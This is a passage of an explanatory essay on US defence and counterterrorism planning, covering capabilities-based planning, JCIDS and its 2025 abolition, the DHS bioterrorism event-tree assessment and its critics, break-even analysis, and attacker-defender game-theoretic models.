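The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), a strategy review that Congress required every four years, made capabilities-based planning official policy. Officials had largely finished it before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Donald Rumsfeld, the Defense Secretary, wrote in the foreword that a central aim was to move from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model, which would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be or where a war might occur.

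The Department of Defense still wanted to be able to defeat attacks in two theatres in overlapping periods, and to win decisively in one of them if the president chose. It stopped tailoring the force to Iraq and Korea in particular, and added other tasks: defending the United States itself, keeping forces in four regions to deter attacks, and running a limited number of smaller operations. It also denied that it was giving up planning for two conflicts in order to plan for fewer. In 2002 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, described the review as a shift away from the long-standing threat-based model. The review's language had shifted, but planners could still start from two wars when working out how large the force should be.

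In 2003 the Pentagon built the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) around capabilities-based planning. Planners were supposed to identify a mission that the armed forces could not carry out, and only then ask whether new equipment, training or tactics would close the gap. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) reports that in practice the services wrote long justifications for new programmes, which then passed through many layers of approval by the Joint Staff, the body that serves the chiefs of all the services.

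Homeland security officials used a similar method after President George W. Bush ordered a national preparedness goal in December 2003. The federal government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear explosion, a release of anthrax and a cyber attack, and the others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Officials used the scenarios to work out what responders would have to do, then used those tasks to draw up the Target Capabilities List, which had 37 entries in its 2007 edition.

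The approach suits emergency response well. A hospital that can take in several hundred extra patients is useful after an anthrax attack, an earthquake or an influenza outbreak. The approach suits prevention less well, since stopping a bomber and preparing for a hurricane have little in common. A small town also could not work out from a list of capabilities how much of each one to buy. In 2011 the Obama administration replaced the list with a shorter set of "core capabilities", and federal officials then asked states and cities to assess their own threats and hazards and set their own targets.

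### What critics said

The Pentagon adopted the phrase before it had agreed on a meaning. Officials used "capability" for the seizure of a port, the landing that achieved it and the marines who landed. By 2005 they had settled on a definition that began "the ability to achieve a desired effect under specified standards and conditions", which is broad enough to cover almost anything. Davis had wanted planners to judge programmes by the missions they made possible, but because the term was so loose, an office could call its existing programme a capability and change nothing else.

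Scenarios also came back, because analysts cannot test a force against uncertainty in general. The Pentagon began building a shared library of scenarios and data for all the services. Davis had expected this, writing that serious planning needs concrete cases and objecting only to planners who used one or two of them as specifications. He made a more damaging criticism in 2002, when he wrote that the department had become good at listing different wars but still studied each one as a single script with fixed assumptions. Varying the assumptions within each war takes far more analysis. Many military assets also serve several missions at once, so analysts struggle to say how much of a drone's cost to charge to each.

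*Bad Idea*, a 2017 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institution in Washington, quotes another complaint. Sharon Burke had charged that the method drove "artificial selection" in favour of big, expensive weapons. This is plausible because under JCIDS a service that wanted a weapon also wrote the case that a gap existed. Davis's scorecard would have favoured cheap bombs and a headquarters instead. But a scorecard only affects what the services buy if somebody above them is willing to overrule them, and the services controlled most of the money and analysts. In the decades up to 2007, each service's share of the defence budget barely moved, even though the wars and the overall budget changed a great deal.

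Colonel Michael Pietrucha complained that capabilities-based planning had "effectively preempted strategy development". His worry is reasonable, because good strategy often depends on an opponent's particular weaknesses, such as a fuel supply that runs through one strait, and a planner who refuses to name the opponent cannot look for them. Tony Balasevicius, another critic CSIS quotes, wanted threat-based planning back because a known enemy gives clear benchmarks.

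The essay replies that planners largely don't have to choose between threats and capabilities, because capabilities-based planners also assess threats, and assess more of them. Davis had similarly called the comparison with threat-based planning a red herring. The essay also notes that planners in the 1990s prepared for Iraq to invade its neighbours and for North Korea to invade the South. In the following years, the United States invaded Iraq, fought long campaigns against insurgents, and had to deter advanced nuclear states, while North Korea did not invade.

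This answers the claim that capabilities-based planners ignored enemies, but it only partly answers Balasevicius. CSIS concedes that a particular scenario is more useful when planners are surer of it. If one opponent is much more dangerous than the rest, preparing for 15 conflicts takes money from the one that matters most. The essay concludes that the term itself can't be saved, partly because the 2001 review explained it so badly.

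### The return of named enemies

Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld in December 2006, complained in 2008 of "next-war-itis", the habit of favouring what a future conflict might require over what troops needed in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2009 he proposed to stop buying the F-22 at 187 aircraft. Davis had reached a similar view of the F-22 in 2002, using a hypothetical example rather than the needs of current wars. He suggested that some F-22s were highly valuable but that larger purchases would be poor value for money, because the aircraft provides most of its benefit early in a campaign.

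The 2018 National Defense Strategy returned planners to named enemies, China and Russia, which were stronger than Iraq or North Korea had been. It put competition with them ahead of terrorism. According to the United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy*, Elbridge Colby, the strategy's principal author, said the change required "a fundamental shift" in planning and investment. The Pentagon would give lower priority to terrorist groups, insurgents, Iran and North Korea, and would assume that it could sustain a war with only one major power at a time.

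On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to abolish JCIDS within 120 days and return the job of setting requirements to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Critics had long called JCIDS too slow, especially when China was developing weapons quickly. A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) welcomed the speed but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

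*Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025), a second order dated 7 November, gave officials another 120 days to withdraw the JCIDS manuals. (President Trump had renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War by executive order.) The council of senior officers that used to approve the services' requirements must now leave that to the services, except where the law says otherwise. Instead, it ranks the main military problems facing the joint force each year, drawing on the National Defense Strategy and other guidance. A new board picks problems from the top of the list and recommends money for solving them from a reserve in the budget, and engineers test possible solutions with industry and the services.

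The next strategy came out on 23 January 2026. Its first priority is the United States and the Western Hemisphere, and its second is a favourable balance of power with China in the Indo-Pacific, according to *US National Defense Strategy* (2026) from the Polish research centre OSW. McBrien's *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) lists separate sections on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and one on the danger that several opponents might act together. The Pentagon still uses its long-standing two-conflict framework but now expects allies to take on the second conflict, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. These accounts rest on the public version, which KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* stresses is only an unclassified summary of a longer document. The classified version may cover a much wider range of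 wars.

### What lasted

Paying less attention to who the enemy was made sense in the 1990s, when nobody could say whom the United States would fight next. It lost its appeal once most planners agreed that the enemy to plan for was China, which was building a force designed largely to keep American forces out of the western Pacific. The JCIDS paperwork also failed, but because it required the services to describe what they wanted in terms of capabilities and gave the officials who reviewed those descriptions little power to choose something else.

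Much of Davis's method did not depend on either of these. In 2002 he wanted senior leaders to concentrate on a short list of difficult missions shared by all the services, to look for solutions other than new weapons, and to weigh programmes against each other as a portfolio. The Office of the Secretary of War asked for all of this in 2025 without using his term for it, and kept an existing process called "capability portfolio management". Tying funding to the ranked problems may also fix a weakness in JCIDS, if the new board can overrule a service in practice.

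The 2025 order does not require planners to test a proposed solution against many different versions of the same war. This was the most original part of Davis's method, and he said the Pentagon had not yet learned it. Planners can run such tests even after naming an enemy. If they are sure that the opponent will be China, they still do not know whether they will have a day's warning or a month's, which allies will let them use their bases, or how long Chinese air defences will hold.

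## Estimate how likely attacks are

Davis's scorecard gave one class of war twice the weight of another. Officials who set such weights have to consider how likely each kind of war is, as well as how bad it would be, even if they never write down a probability. Risk analysts argue that every decision about security spending involves a judgement like this, and that people make better decisions when they state the judgement as a number.

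Suppose a city can spend $1 million on either its port or its stadium. If an attack came, the work at the port would prevent $20 million of damage and the work at the stadium $60 million. Choosing the port makes sense only if an attack there is more than three times as likely as one at the stadium, or if the city has another reason, such as a law that requires it to protect the port. The officials may never have thought about how much more likely an attack on the port would have to be. Once they see the ratio, the police can tell them if it is far too high, and they can reconsider.

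Officials who describe a danger in words rather than numbers are harder to correct, because readers cannot tell exactly what they mean. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from 1951, when American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". State Department staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds he had in mind. He said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than they had assumed. Kent then asked the others who had agreed to that wording, and their answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against.

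The argument for estimating likelihood is also moral, because money spent guarding against an unlikely attack could have saved more lives elsewhere. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, calls it "irresponsible and, because human lives are at stake, immoral" to spend without making that comparison. He and Mark Stewart, an Australian engineer, estimated that the rise in US federal homeland security spending after 2001 cost between $64 million and $600 million for each life saved, while safety regulators aim for $1 million to $10 million. Nobody knows how many people terrorists would have killed without the spending, but even the lowest estimate is more than six times the regulators' upper limit.

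### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Most analysts start from the three-part formula:

**risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

Nuclear security engineers use the same equation but set the threat term, the attack probability, to 1. Risk analysts try to estimate it.

Analysts can often estimate the vulnerability from engineering calculations and mock attacks, and the consequence from models of, say, how a gas spreads through a station or how long a port would stay shut. The attack probability is the hardest term to estimate. A database of past attacks can provide a first estimate. If attackers have struck a country's 300 rail depots 12 times in 20 years, the average depot has a 1 in 500 chance of an attack each year. Intelligence agencies can then judge whether any group now has the motive and the means to attack depots. Analysts also use structured expert judgement, or elicitation,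 in which they ask specialists for a best estimate and a range, discuss the reasons, and combine the answers.

Ezell and colleagues point out that experts find it easier to compare the likelihood of attacks than to estimate absolute probabilities. An expert may have no idea how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years, but can reason that a "dirty bomb" made with radioactive material from a hospital is easier to build than a nuclear weapon. A ranking like this helps officials decide what to protect first, but not how much to spend in total.

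Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, lists several faults in the formula. It ignores correlations between the three terms. If thieves would succeed at a warehouse 90 per cent of the time at weekends and 10 per cent of the time during the week, its average vulnerability is about 33 per cent. Thieves who know the routine will come at the weekend, so the formula understates the risk by almost a factor of three. The risks to separate targets also cannot always be added together. If either of two power lines can supply a town alone, losing one does little harm but losing both does a great deal, and scoring each line separately does not capture this. The scores also do not show where to spend money, because the site with the highest risk may be expensive to protect.

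Analysts can deal with much of this by working through separate scenarios instead of multiplying averages, and by comparing the risk with and without each measure. Cox's other complaint is harder to answer. He argues that analysts can get ambiguous or mistaken results if they assign probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how those opponents pursue their goals. The US government's assessment of bioterrorism became the main test of this argument.

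### An event tree for bioterrorism

In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. DHS completed the first in January 2006, with the research contractor Battelle Memorial Institute doing much of the work. DHS and Battelle adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for nuclear reactors, and built an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever things could go differently.

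The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a later review, describes the tree's 17 stages in six phases. The number of possible paths multiplies at each phase.

| Phase | Stages | What the branches cover | Possible paths by the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 4 | How often attackers try, the type of target, the agent, the means of spreading it | 8,064 |
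| Acquisition | 2 | Where they get the agent, and whether anyone stops them | 64,512 |
| Production | 6 | How they prepare it, and whether anyone stops them | 13.9 million |
| Transport and storage | 2 | How they move and keep it, and whether anyone stops them | 83.6 million |
| Attack | 2 | Whether anyone stops the attack, and whether they can repeat it | 334 million |
| Response | 1 | Whether and how the authorities detect it | 1.0 billion |

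At five of the stages the authorities have a chance to detect or stop the plot. At the other 12 the attackers make a choice. The analysts put a probability on every branch, including the attackers' choices, and then worked as follows:

1. They took each of 28 biological agents in turn, assumed that attackers had chosen it, and built a tree for that agent alone. Many paths ended early, for instance because the plotters failed to make the agent. The smallest tree had 1,184 scenarios and the largest 192,928.
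2. They drew a probability for each branch from a range that experts had supplied.
3. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that scenario, and combined it with a model's estimate of the deaths.
4. They repeated this 500 times with fresh draws, and recorded the average and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
5. They combined the 28 results, using the experts' view of how likely attackers were to choose each agent.
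6. They divided everything by the total, so that the average risks of all the agents added up to 1.

The main product was a ranking of the agents. Even assuming that attackers used a given agent, a typical scenario had a chance of about 1 in 10 billion. It might kill tens of thousands of people.

Splitting the probability of an attack among many scenarios doesn't reduce the total. If analysts split a 1 in 10 chance evenly among a million scenarios, each has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, but together they still add up to 1 in 10. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, complained that multiplying many small probabilities makes a threat look negligible, and said the same method would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001. This criticism is not quite fair, because the DHS analysts did add up the scenarios. Their total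 is wrong only if the experts' probabilities are wrong or the event tree leaves out what the attackers actually do.

### What the reviewers rejected

Parnell had chaired the committee that reviewed the assessment at DHS's request, and his co-authors had served on it. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), objected mainly to how the analysts had treated terrorists' decisions. Experts had to estimate in advance how likely terrorists were to choose each target and agent. The committee thought the analysis should produce these probabilities instead of taking them as inputs. It pointed out, for example, that if scientists discovered that an agent was much deadlier than they had thought, the terrorists in the model would be no more likely to use it.

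A much smaller tree with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that attackers release an agent. Experts think the attackers would choose an indoor target 60 per cent of the time, killing 8,000 people, and an outdoor target 40 per cent of the time, killing 10,000. The government then installs detectors outdoors, which cut deaths from an outdoor attack to 1,000.

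| How analysts treat the attackers' choice | Expected deaths a year before | Expected deaths a year after | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60–40 split never changes | 88 | 52 | 36 |
| Attackers always choose the deadlier target | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The fixed split makes the detectors seem almost twice as useful as they would be against attackers who notice them and move indoors. In its chapter on remedies, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes three models in which terrorists choose whatever best serves their aims. The simplest keeps much of the existing tree but replaces the terrorists' branches with decisions. The report also suggests exercises in which people play the terrorists, mainly to find out what officials have overlooked.

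The committee was equally critical of the last step in the calculation, in which the analysts divided every result by the total. If a new alarm and quarantine system cut the deaths from every agent by two thirds, the published figures would not change. Officials could see which agents were worse than others, but not whether the danger justified spending $10 million or $10 billion.

The reviewers also found mathematical errors. In their illustration, attackers who have succeeded once succeed again with probability 0.9 each time until somebody stops them, so they carry out 10 attacks on average. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version it supplied later gave 91. The reviewers concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed these problems.

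### What DHS and its supporters replied

DHS (2008) rejected most of this. It noted that the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report the year before, and said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that it had not affected the results. Its White House clients had asked for relative risks, and the analysts could easily remove the normalisation. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the event tree had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. This is only mildly reassuring, since two methods may agree because they share the same assumptions.

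DHS's better argument was that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they supplied the probabilities, and that they had real, though incomplete, information about what terrorists do. The committee's alternatives assumed that attackers know which choices would kill the most people. DHS thought this unrealistic for biological weapons, whose effects the US government could not always predict after a decade of modelling. To use these alternatives properly, analysts would have to find out what terrorists believe about the consequences, which is even harder than observing what they do.

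Ezell and colleagues developed this defence in their 2010 paper. They accepted that attackers adapt, but replied that every probability depends on the circumstances at the time, so analysts can estimate what terrorists would do given today's defences and estimate again when the defences change. In the example above, experts might decide that after the detectors go in, attackers would choose an indoor target 90 per cent of the time. Expected deaths would then fall by 15 a year, from 88 to 73. Ezell and colleagues also warned that analysts often cannot tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, and would therefore show officials the old estimate beside the new one. They concluded that no single model was enough.

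Neither side was neutral. Steven Bennett, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had managed the assessment at DHS, and two of his co-authors had polled risk experts for the department. DHS complained that Parnell had been promoting one of the committee's alternatives at conferences.

Ezell and colleagues are right that experts can revise their estimates, and for a tree with two branches they could do so in an afternoon. But the DHS tree needed at least 5,448 separate probabilities for each agent, and no department could ask experts to reconsider all of them every time it wanted to compare two vaccines or two kinds of detector. If the experts were good, the elicited tree was a reasonable way to rank agents at one moment, but it was a poor way to choose between new defences, which was what the government needed it for. A model of the attacker's choice can recalculate the probabilities immediately when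 the defences change.

### How likely would an attack have to be?

Mueller and Stewart avoid estimating the attack probability by turning the formula round. In break-even analysis, they ask how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself:

**break-even attack probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss from an attack × share of the risk that the measure removes)**

Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and removes 40 per cent of the risk of a $5 billion loss. It saves an average of $2 billion for each attack that would otherwise have succeeded, so it breaks even if there is one such attack every 200 years. Officials have to agree on the other figures, but they only have to agree on whether the probability is higher or lower than 1 in 200 a year. If the measure removes only 10 per cent of the risk, there has to be one such attack every 50 years for it to break even.

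In Slate, Mueller and Stewart estimated that annual American domestic security spending had increased by about $75 billion by 2009. Their table in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* gives the number of attacks that would have to occur each year, without any counterterrorism measures, to begin to justify that increase. The figures below use their method and the losses in their table.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed each year if spending removes 10% of the risk | Attacks needed each year if it removes 25% |
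|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting | $100 million | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| Boston or Times Square bombing | $500 million | 1,500 | 600 |
| London bombing | $5 billion | 150 | 60 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The table is strong evidence that the threat of shootings and ordinary bombings can't justify the spending. The evidence is much weaker for the threat of a nuclear bomb in New York, because one attack every 17 years would be enough to justify the spending if it removed a quarter of the risk. That is still a very high rate for something that has never happened.

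Stewart and Mueller, in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the method to three measures against a repeat of the 11 September attacks. One was a second barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open. Fitting barriers to all American airliners would cost $13.5 million a year, and would be worth the cost if the chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeded 0.5 per cent a year. For a programme that trains and arms pilots, the threshold was 2 per cent. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, would be worth its cost only if there were more than two otherwise successful attacks every year. They therefore examined a policy of installing the barriers, doubling the armed pilots' budget to $44 million, and cutting the marshals' budget by three quarters to $300 million.

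The result depends heavily on how much the marshals add to the other layers of security. They cost about $1.2 billion a year, so a threshold of more than two attacks a year implies that they save less than $600 million per attack, or about 1 per cent of the risk if a successful attack cost $50 billion. It is hard to believe that without marshals two more hijackings like those of 2001 would succeed every year, so on that assumption the marshals look hard to justify. Somebody who thought that they removed 20 per cent of the risk would get a threshold of one attack every eight years, and might keep them.

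The analysis also covers only a direct repeat of the 2001 attacks, so it leaves out the benefit of marshals stopping a bomber or a violent passenger. Deterrence would count in the marshals' favour and threat shifting would count against them, but both are difficult to put into the formula. Break-even analysis multiplies the same factors as the original formula, so Cox's criticisms apply to it too.

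### Nuclear weapons sites

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, guards American nuclear weapons and the material for making them. Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the department uses a design basis threat. With budgets tight, the National Academies had to advise the department on how to add to this approach, and one obvious option was to quantify the risks.

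The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011) advised against estimating how likely attacks are. It concluded that assessing security risks more quantitatively or more precisely would not help the Department of Energy balance cost, security and operations better, mainly because analysts have no comprehensive basis for working out the strategies that "a malicious, creative, and deliberate adversary might employ", or how probable each one is. It did recommend structured ways of thinking about risk, which could help the department understand its vulnerabilities and decide where to spend money.

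The committee's point about strategies concerns more than missing data. An analyst who cannot list every way to steal a weapon cannot build a complete event tree, even with a perfect probability for every branch it includes. People who write a design basis threat face the same problem, though they do not claim that their list is complete.

Break-even analysis does not help much here either. Suppose a theft would cause a loss of $1 trillion, and a measure that costs $100 million a year would remove 10 per cent of the risk. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of such a theft is above 1 in 1,000 a year. One official might put the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and no evidence would show which was closer.

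### Where the method works best

Estimates of likelihood are most useful for attacks that are frequent, recorded and slow to change, such as shoplifting, burglary and payment-card fraud. A chain of shops with 400 burglaries a year can predict next year's number to within about 10 per cent if nothing else changes, and can compare shops that have a new lock with shops that don't. Burglars adapt, but the change shows up in the records within months, so the company can revise its estimate.

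Analysts have very little data on rare attacks. Twenty years without an attack are statistically compatible with any yearly probability up to about 1 in 7. To show from the record alone that the probability is below the 1 in 200 in the earlier example, a country would need about 600 years without an attack, and its enemies and their weapons would change many times in that period. Brown and Cox's argument that attackers can read the defender's estimates and change their plans is also more serious for rare attacks, because the defender may learn of the change only from a disaster.

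Poor records make attack rates hard to estimate even when attacks are common. Companies do not always notice that somebody has copied their data, and those that notice may keep quiet, so a count of known thefts is too low by an unknown amount. A company that sells access to an AI system can probably count attempts at petty fraud well enough to estimate next month's, but thefts of model weights are too rare and too easy to miss to estimate this way.

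## Model what the attacker will choose

Game theorists object that risk analysts estimate the probability of an attack on each target before deciding how to defend them. Attackers who can see the defences choose a target afterwards, so the probability that they pick a given target depends on the defences there and everywhere else. Game theorists therefore derive attack probabilities from the defences instead of using them as an input.

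Suppose somebody owns two sites. An attack would cost $100 million at site A and $80 million at site B, and analysts expect 80 per cent of attacks to be on A. The owner can afford either to protect only A, which would cut the loss there to $10 million, or to halve the loss at both sites.

| Plan ($ million) | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss if 80% of attacks are on A | Loss if attackers see the defences and choose the worse target |
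|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| Everything on A | 10 | 80 | 24 | 80 |
| Money split | 50 | 40 | 48 | 50 |

Analysts who trust their estimate would spend everything on A, because that halves the average loss compared with splitting the money. A game theorist would split it, because attackers who see that A is well protected will go to B. Shifting a little of the money from B to A, until the losses at the two sites were equal, would bring the worst case slightly below 50. If a regulator required both sites to be as well protected as A would be with all the money, the owner could not afford it.

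The analysts' estimate may have been right before the owner spent anything, but protecting A makes it wrong if attackers notice. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that attackers see the defences and choose the target where the loss would be greater, and that otherwise the 80–20 estimate holds. Spending everything on A then leads to an average loss of $40.8 million, against $48.6 million for splitting the money. If the chance is 70 per cent, splitting is better, with an average loss of $49.4 million against $63.2 million. The two plans have the same average loss when the chance is about 44 per cent.

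Golany and colleagues, who proved the rule of concentrating money against chance events and spreading it against a strategic attacker, also found that neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk. In the earlier example of the two depots, proportional division does worse than the best policy for either threat. Dividing the $6 million nine to one, to match the storm's odds, leaves an expected loss of $5.1 million from the storm, compared with $4.6 million if it all goes to the first depot. Against an attacker who picks the weaker depot, the loss is $9.4 million, compared with $7 million for an equal split.

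### Estimates that attackers can use

Brown and Cox wrote their 2011 paper to show that judging how likely a terrorist is to act differs fundamentally from judging how likely a machine is to fail. Ezell and colleagues had argued that there is "no fundamental difference" between the two.

Brown and Cox begin with an attacker who knows the defender's estimate. Suppose experts give five possible attacks probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard to carry out. The attacker therefore chooses the third, which the experts gave 15 per cent. Someone who knew nothing and gave each attack 20 per cent would have forecast the attack better. This is the basis of Brown and Cox's claim that an estimate can be worse than a random guess.

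An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Attackers who are unsure what will work may copy whichever attack the defender's experts think most likely to succeed. The experts then appear to have predicted the attack, but a random ranking presented as theirs would have come true just as reliably.

An attack's chance of success also depends on how long the attackers are willing to wait. Suppose a site's guarding varies, so that an attack would have a 10 per cent chance of success on a third of days, 50 per cent on another third and 90 per cent on the rest. Attackers who strike without waiting succeed half the time. Those who wait for at least a 50 per cent chance succeed 70 per cent of the time, and those who wait for the best days succeed 90 per cent of the time, though they wait three days on average. The "vulnerability" in the risk formula could be 50, 70 or 90 per cent, depending on when the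 attackers choose to strike, which the formula leaves out.

Their main numerical example holds even if the defender keeps the estimate secret. Attackers have the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working and plan B 60 per cent. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. The best defence depends on what the attackers can find out through research before they choose. An analyst who ignored that research would predict plan B and defend heavily against it. Brown and Cox work out the attack probabilities for the three cases below, and the expected deaths follow from their assumptions.

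| What attackers can learn in advance | Chance they try A | Chance they try B | Expected deaths, no defence | Expected deaths, heavy defence against B | Expected deaths, light defence against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes their choice | 0 | 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

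In the middle row, attackers try B if their research shows it will work, and otherwise gamble on A. Heavy defence against B then saves 540,000 lives, and light defence against both plans saves 576,000. In the last row, attackers choose A if both plans would work and call off the attack if neither would.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for a defender who doesn't know what the attackers can learn. The defender lists all the probabilities that are consistent with what they know, instead of settling on one, and chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the light defence against both plans, which never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths. If the attackers learn nothing, though, it leads to twice as many expected deaths as the best defence would.

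They also say that the defender faces the lowest risk when attackers can research both plans, because that is the only case in which there may be no attack. The chance of an attempt is lowest in that case, but the number of deaths is not. Without any defence, well-informed attackers succeed 72 per cent of the time and uninformed ones 60 per cent, because the attempts that well-informed attackers give up are the ones that would have failed.

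### The exchange with Ezell

Ezell and a colleague, Collins, objected in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in the same issue, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have. In their example of elite and ordinary attackers, the defender's records made the harder attack look four times as easy, and analysts could not have corrected the mistake by thinking more carefully about those records.

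Ezell also complained that nobody had shown that the methods behind these "toy examples" would scale up to real problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right that it disproves the general reliability of the risk formula, but it does not show how often the formula misleads real officials.

The sharpest disagreement was about whether experts do worse than chance. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgement* (2005) as evidence that expert forecasts of what other countries, fighters or political leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell called this "aloof" and pointed to a crisis early-warning system, developed by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that had to reach 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found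 that a naive model could nearly meet both targets. The naive model used facts such as population and mountainous terrain but mostly assumed that whatever had been happening would continue, so it would miss the start and end of every conflict.

This refutes Ezell's example, but neither side had tested forecasts of terrorist attacks. Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics. The proof that an estimate can do worse than a random guess also holds only if the attacker knows or can infer the estimate and acts on it. Keeping the document secret may not prevent this, since attackers can often see where the money was spent.

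### Defend, attack, respond

Brown had already helped to design an alternative, which the National Research Council printed as an appendix to its 2008 review of the bioterrorism assessment. Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, argue that spending on the scale needed to protect a whole country cannot be hidden from taxpayers, and so cannot be hidden from terrorists. Their defender-attacker-defender model has three stages:

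1. The defender spends a limited budget on defences, such as a stock of vaccine.
2. The attackers see what the defender has bought and choose the attack, or mixture of attacks, that will do the most damage.
3. The defender responds with whatever the first stage paid for, for instance by distributing the vaccine.

The model looks for the purchases that make the worst outcome as small as possible:

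**expected damage = min (over defences) max (over attacks) min (over responses) of [damage from the attack − damage the response prevents]**

In their small example, the defender can buy programmes that cost 2, 3 or 5 units, and attackers can choose from three attacks.

| Budget | What the defender buys | What the attackers do | Expected damage after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Any of the three | 10 |
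| 2 | The programme costing 2 | The first attack | 9 |
| 3 | The programme costing 3 | The second or third, with equal probability | 6.5 |
| 5 | The programmes costing 2 and 3 | The first or third, with equal probability | 3.5 |

With a budget of 3, the three attacks would do damage of 6, 8 and 7 before any response. One response reduces the damage from the second or the third attack by 1, and another reduces the damage from the second alone by 2. If responders split their effort evenly between the two responses, the second and third attacks both do 6.5. Attackers who favoured the second attack would let responders concentrate on it, and attackers who favoured the third would do less damage even before any response. Attackers therefore do best by choosing each half the time, a probability that comes from the model rather than from expert estimates.

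The figure of 6.5 is pessimistic because responders have to divide their effort without knowing which attack they face. If they could identify it first, the worst case would be 6. With 5 units, the defender could also buy the most expensive programme, but that would leave damage of 6.

Brown and colleagues would still consult experts, but would ask them about attackers' resources and abilities instead of probabilities. In the bioterrorism assessment, the experts had explained their reasoning in terms of those resources and abilities, then converted it into labels such as "likely", which stood for a probability of 0.5. The model would use the resources and abilities directly, much as a design basis threat does, and calculate what attackers would choose. Officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School and their teachers had used such methods in more than 100 studies of infrastructure since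 2001, and one version finds the weak points of electricity grids. Engineers can calculate how much power a grid would lose without a given substation, but it is much harder to calculate how many people a new germ would kill.

The method also becomes too hard to solve when the two sides take turns many times. Brown and his co-authors said that nobody could solve a model with as many stages as the bioterrorism event tree if every choice was all-or-nothing. They proposed merging stages and letting attackers mix their options, which exaggerates what attackers can do, sometimes greatly.

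Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, built a version for bioterrorism. The defender makes decisions before the attack, the attackers make theirs during it, and the defender acts again afterwards. The model uses probabilities only for matters of chance, such as whether the attack goes as planned, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. It can calculate the risk with current defences and how far a new investment would reduce it.

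They compared this with a standard assessment and found that the two could rank the risks differently and that the standard assessment could underestimate them. Because their data were invented, the comparison showed that such errors can happen, but not how large they were in the government's real assessment. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), they still wanted to use probabilistic risk assessment to judge attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks.

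### Deriving probabilities from the attacker's aims

Most game theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims, beliefs and options, and knows that the other knows its own. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call this unrealistic for counterterrorism, where both sides hide this information. Their method, adversarial risk analysis, advises only the defender. It uses an attack probability, but calculates it from the defender's uncertain beliefs about what the attackers want.

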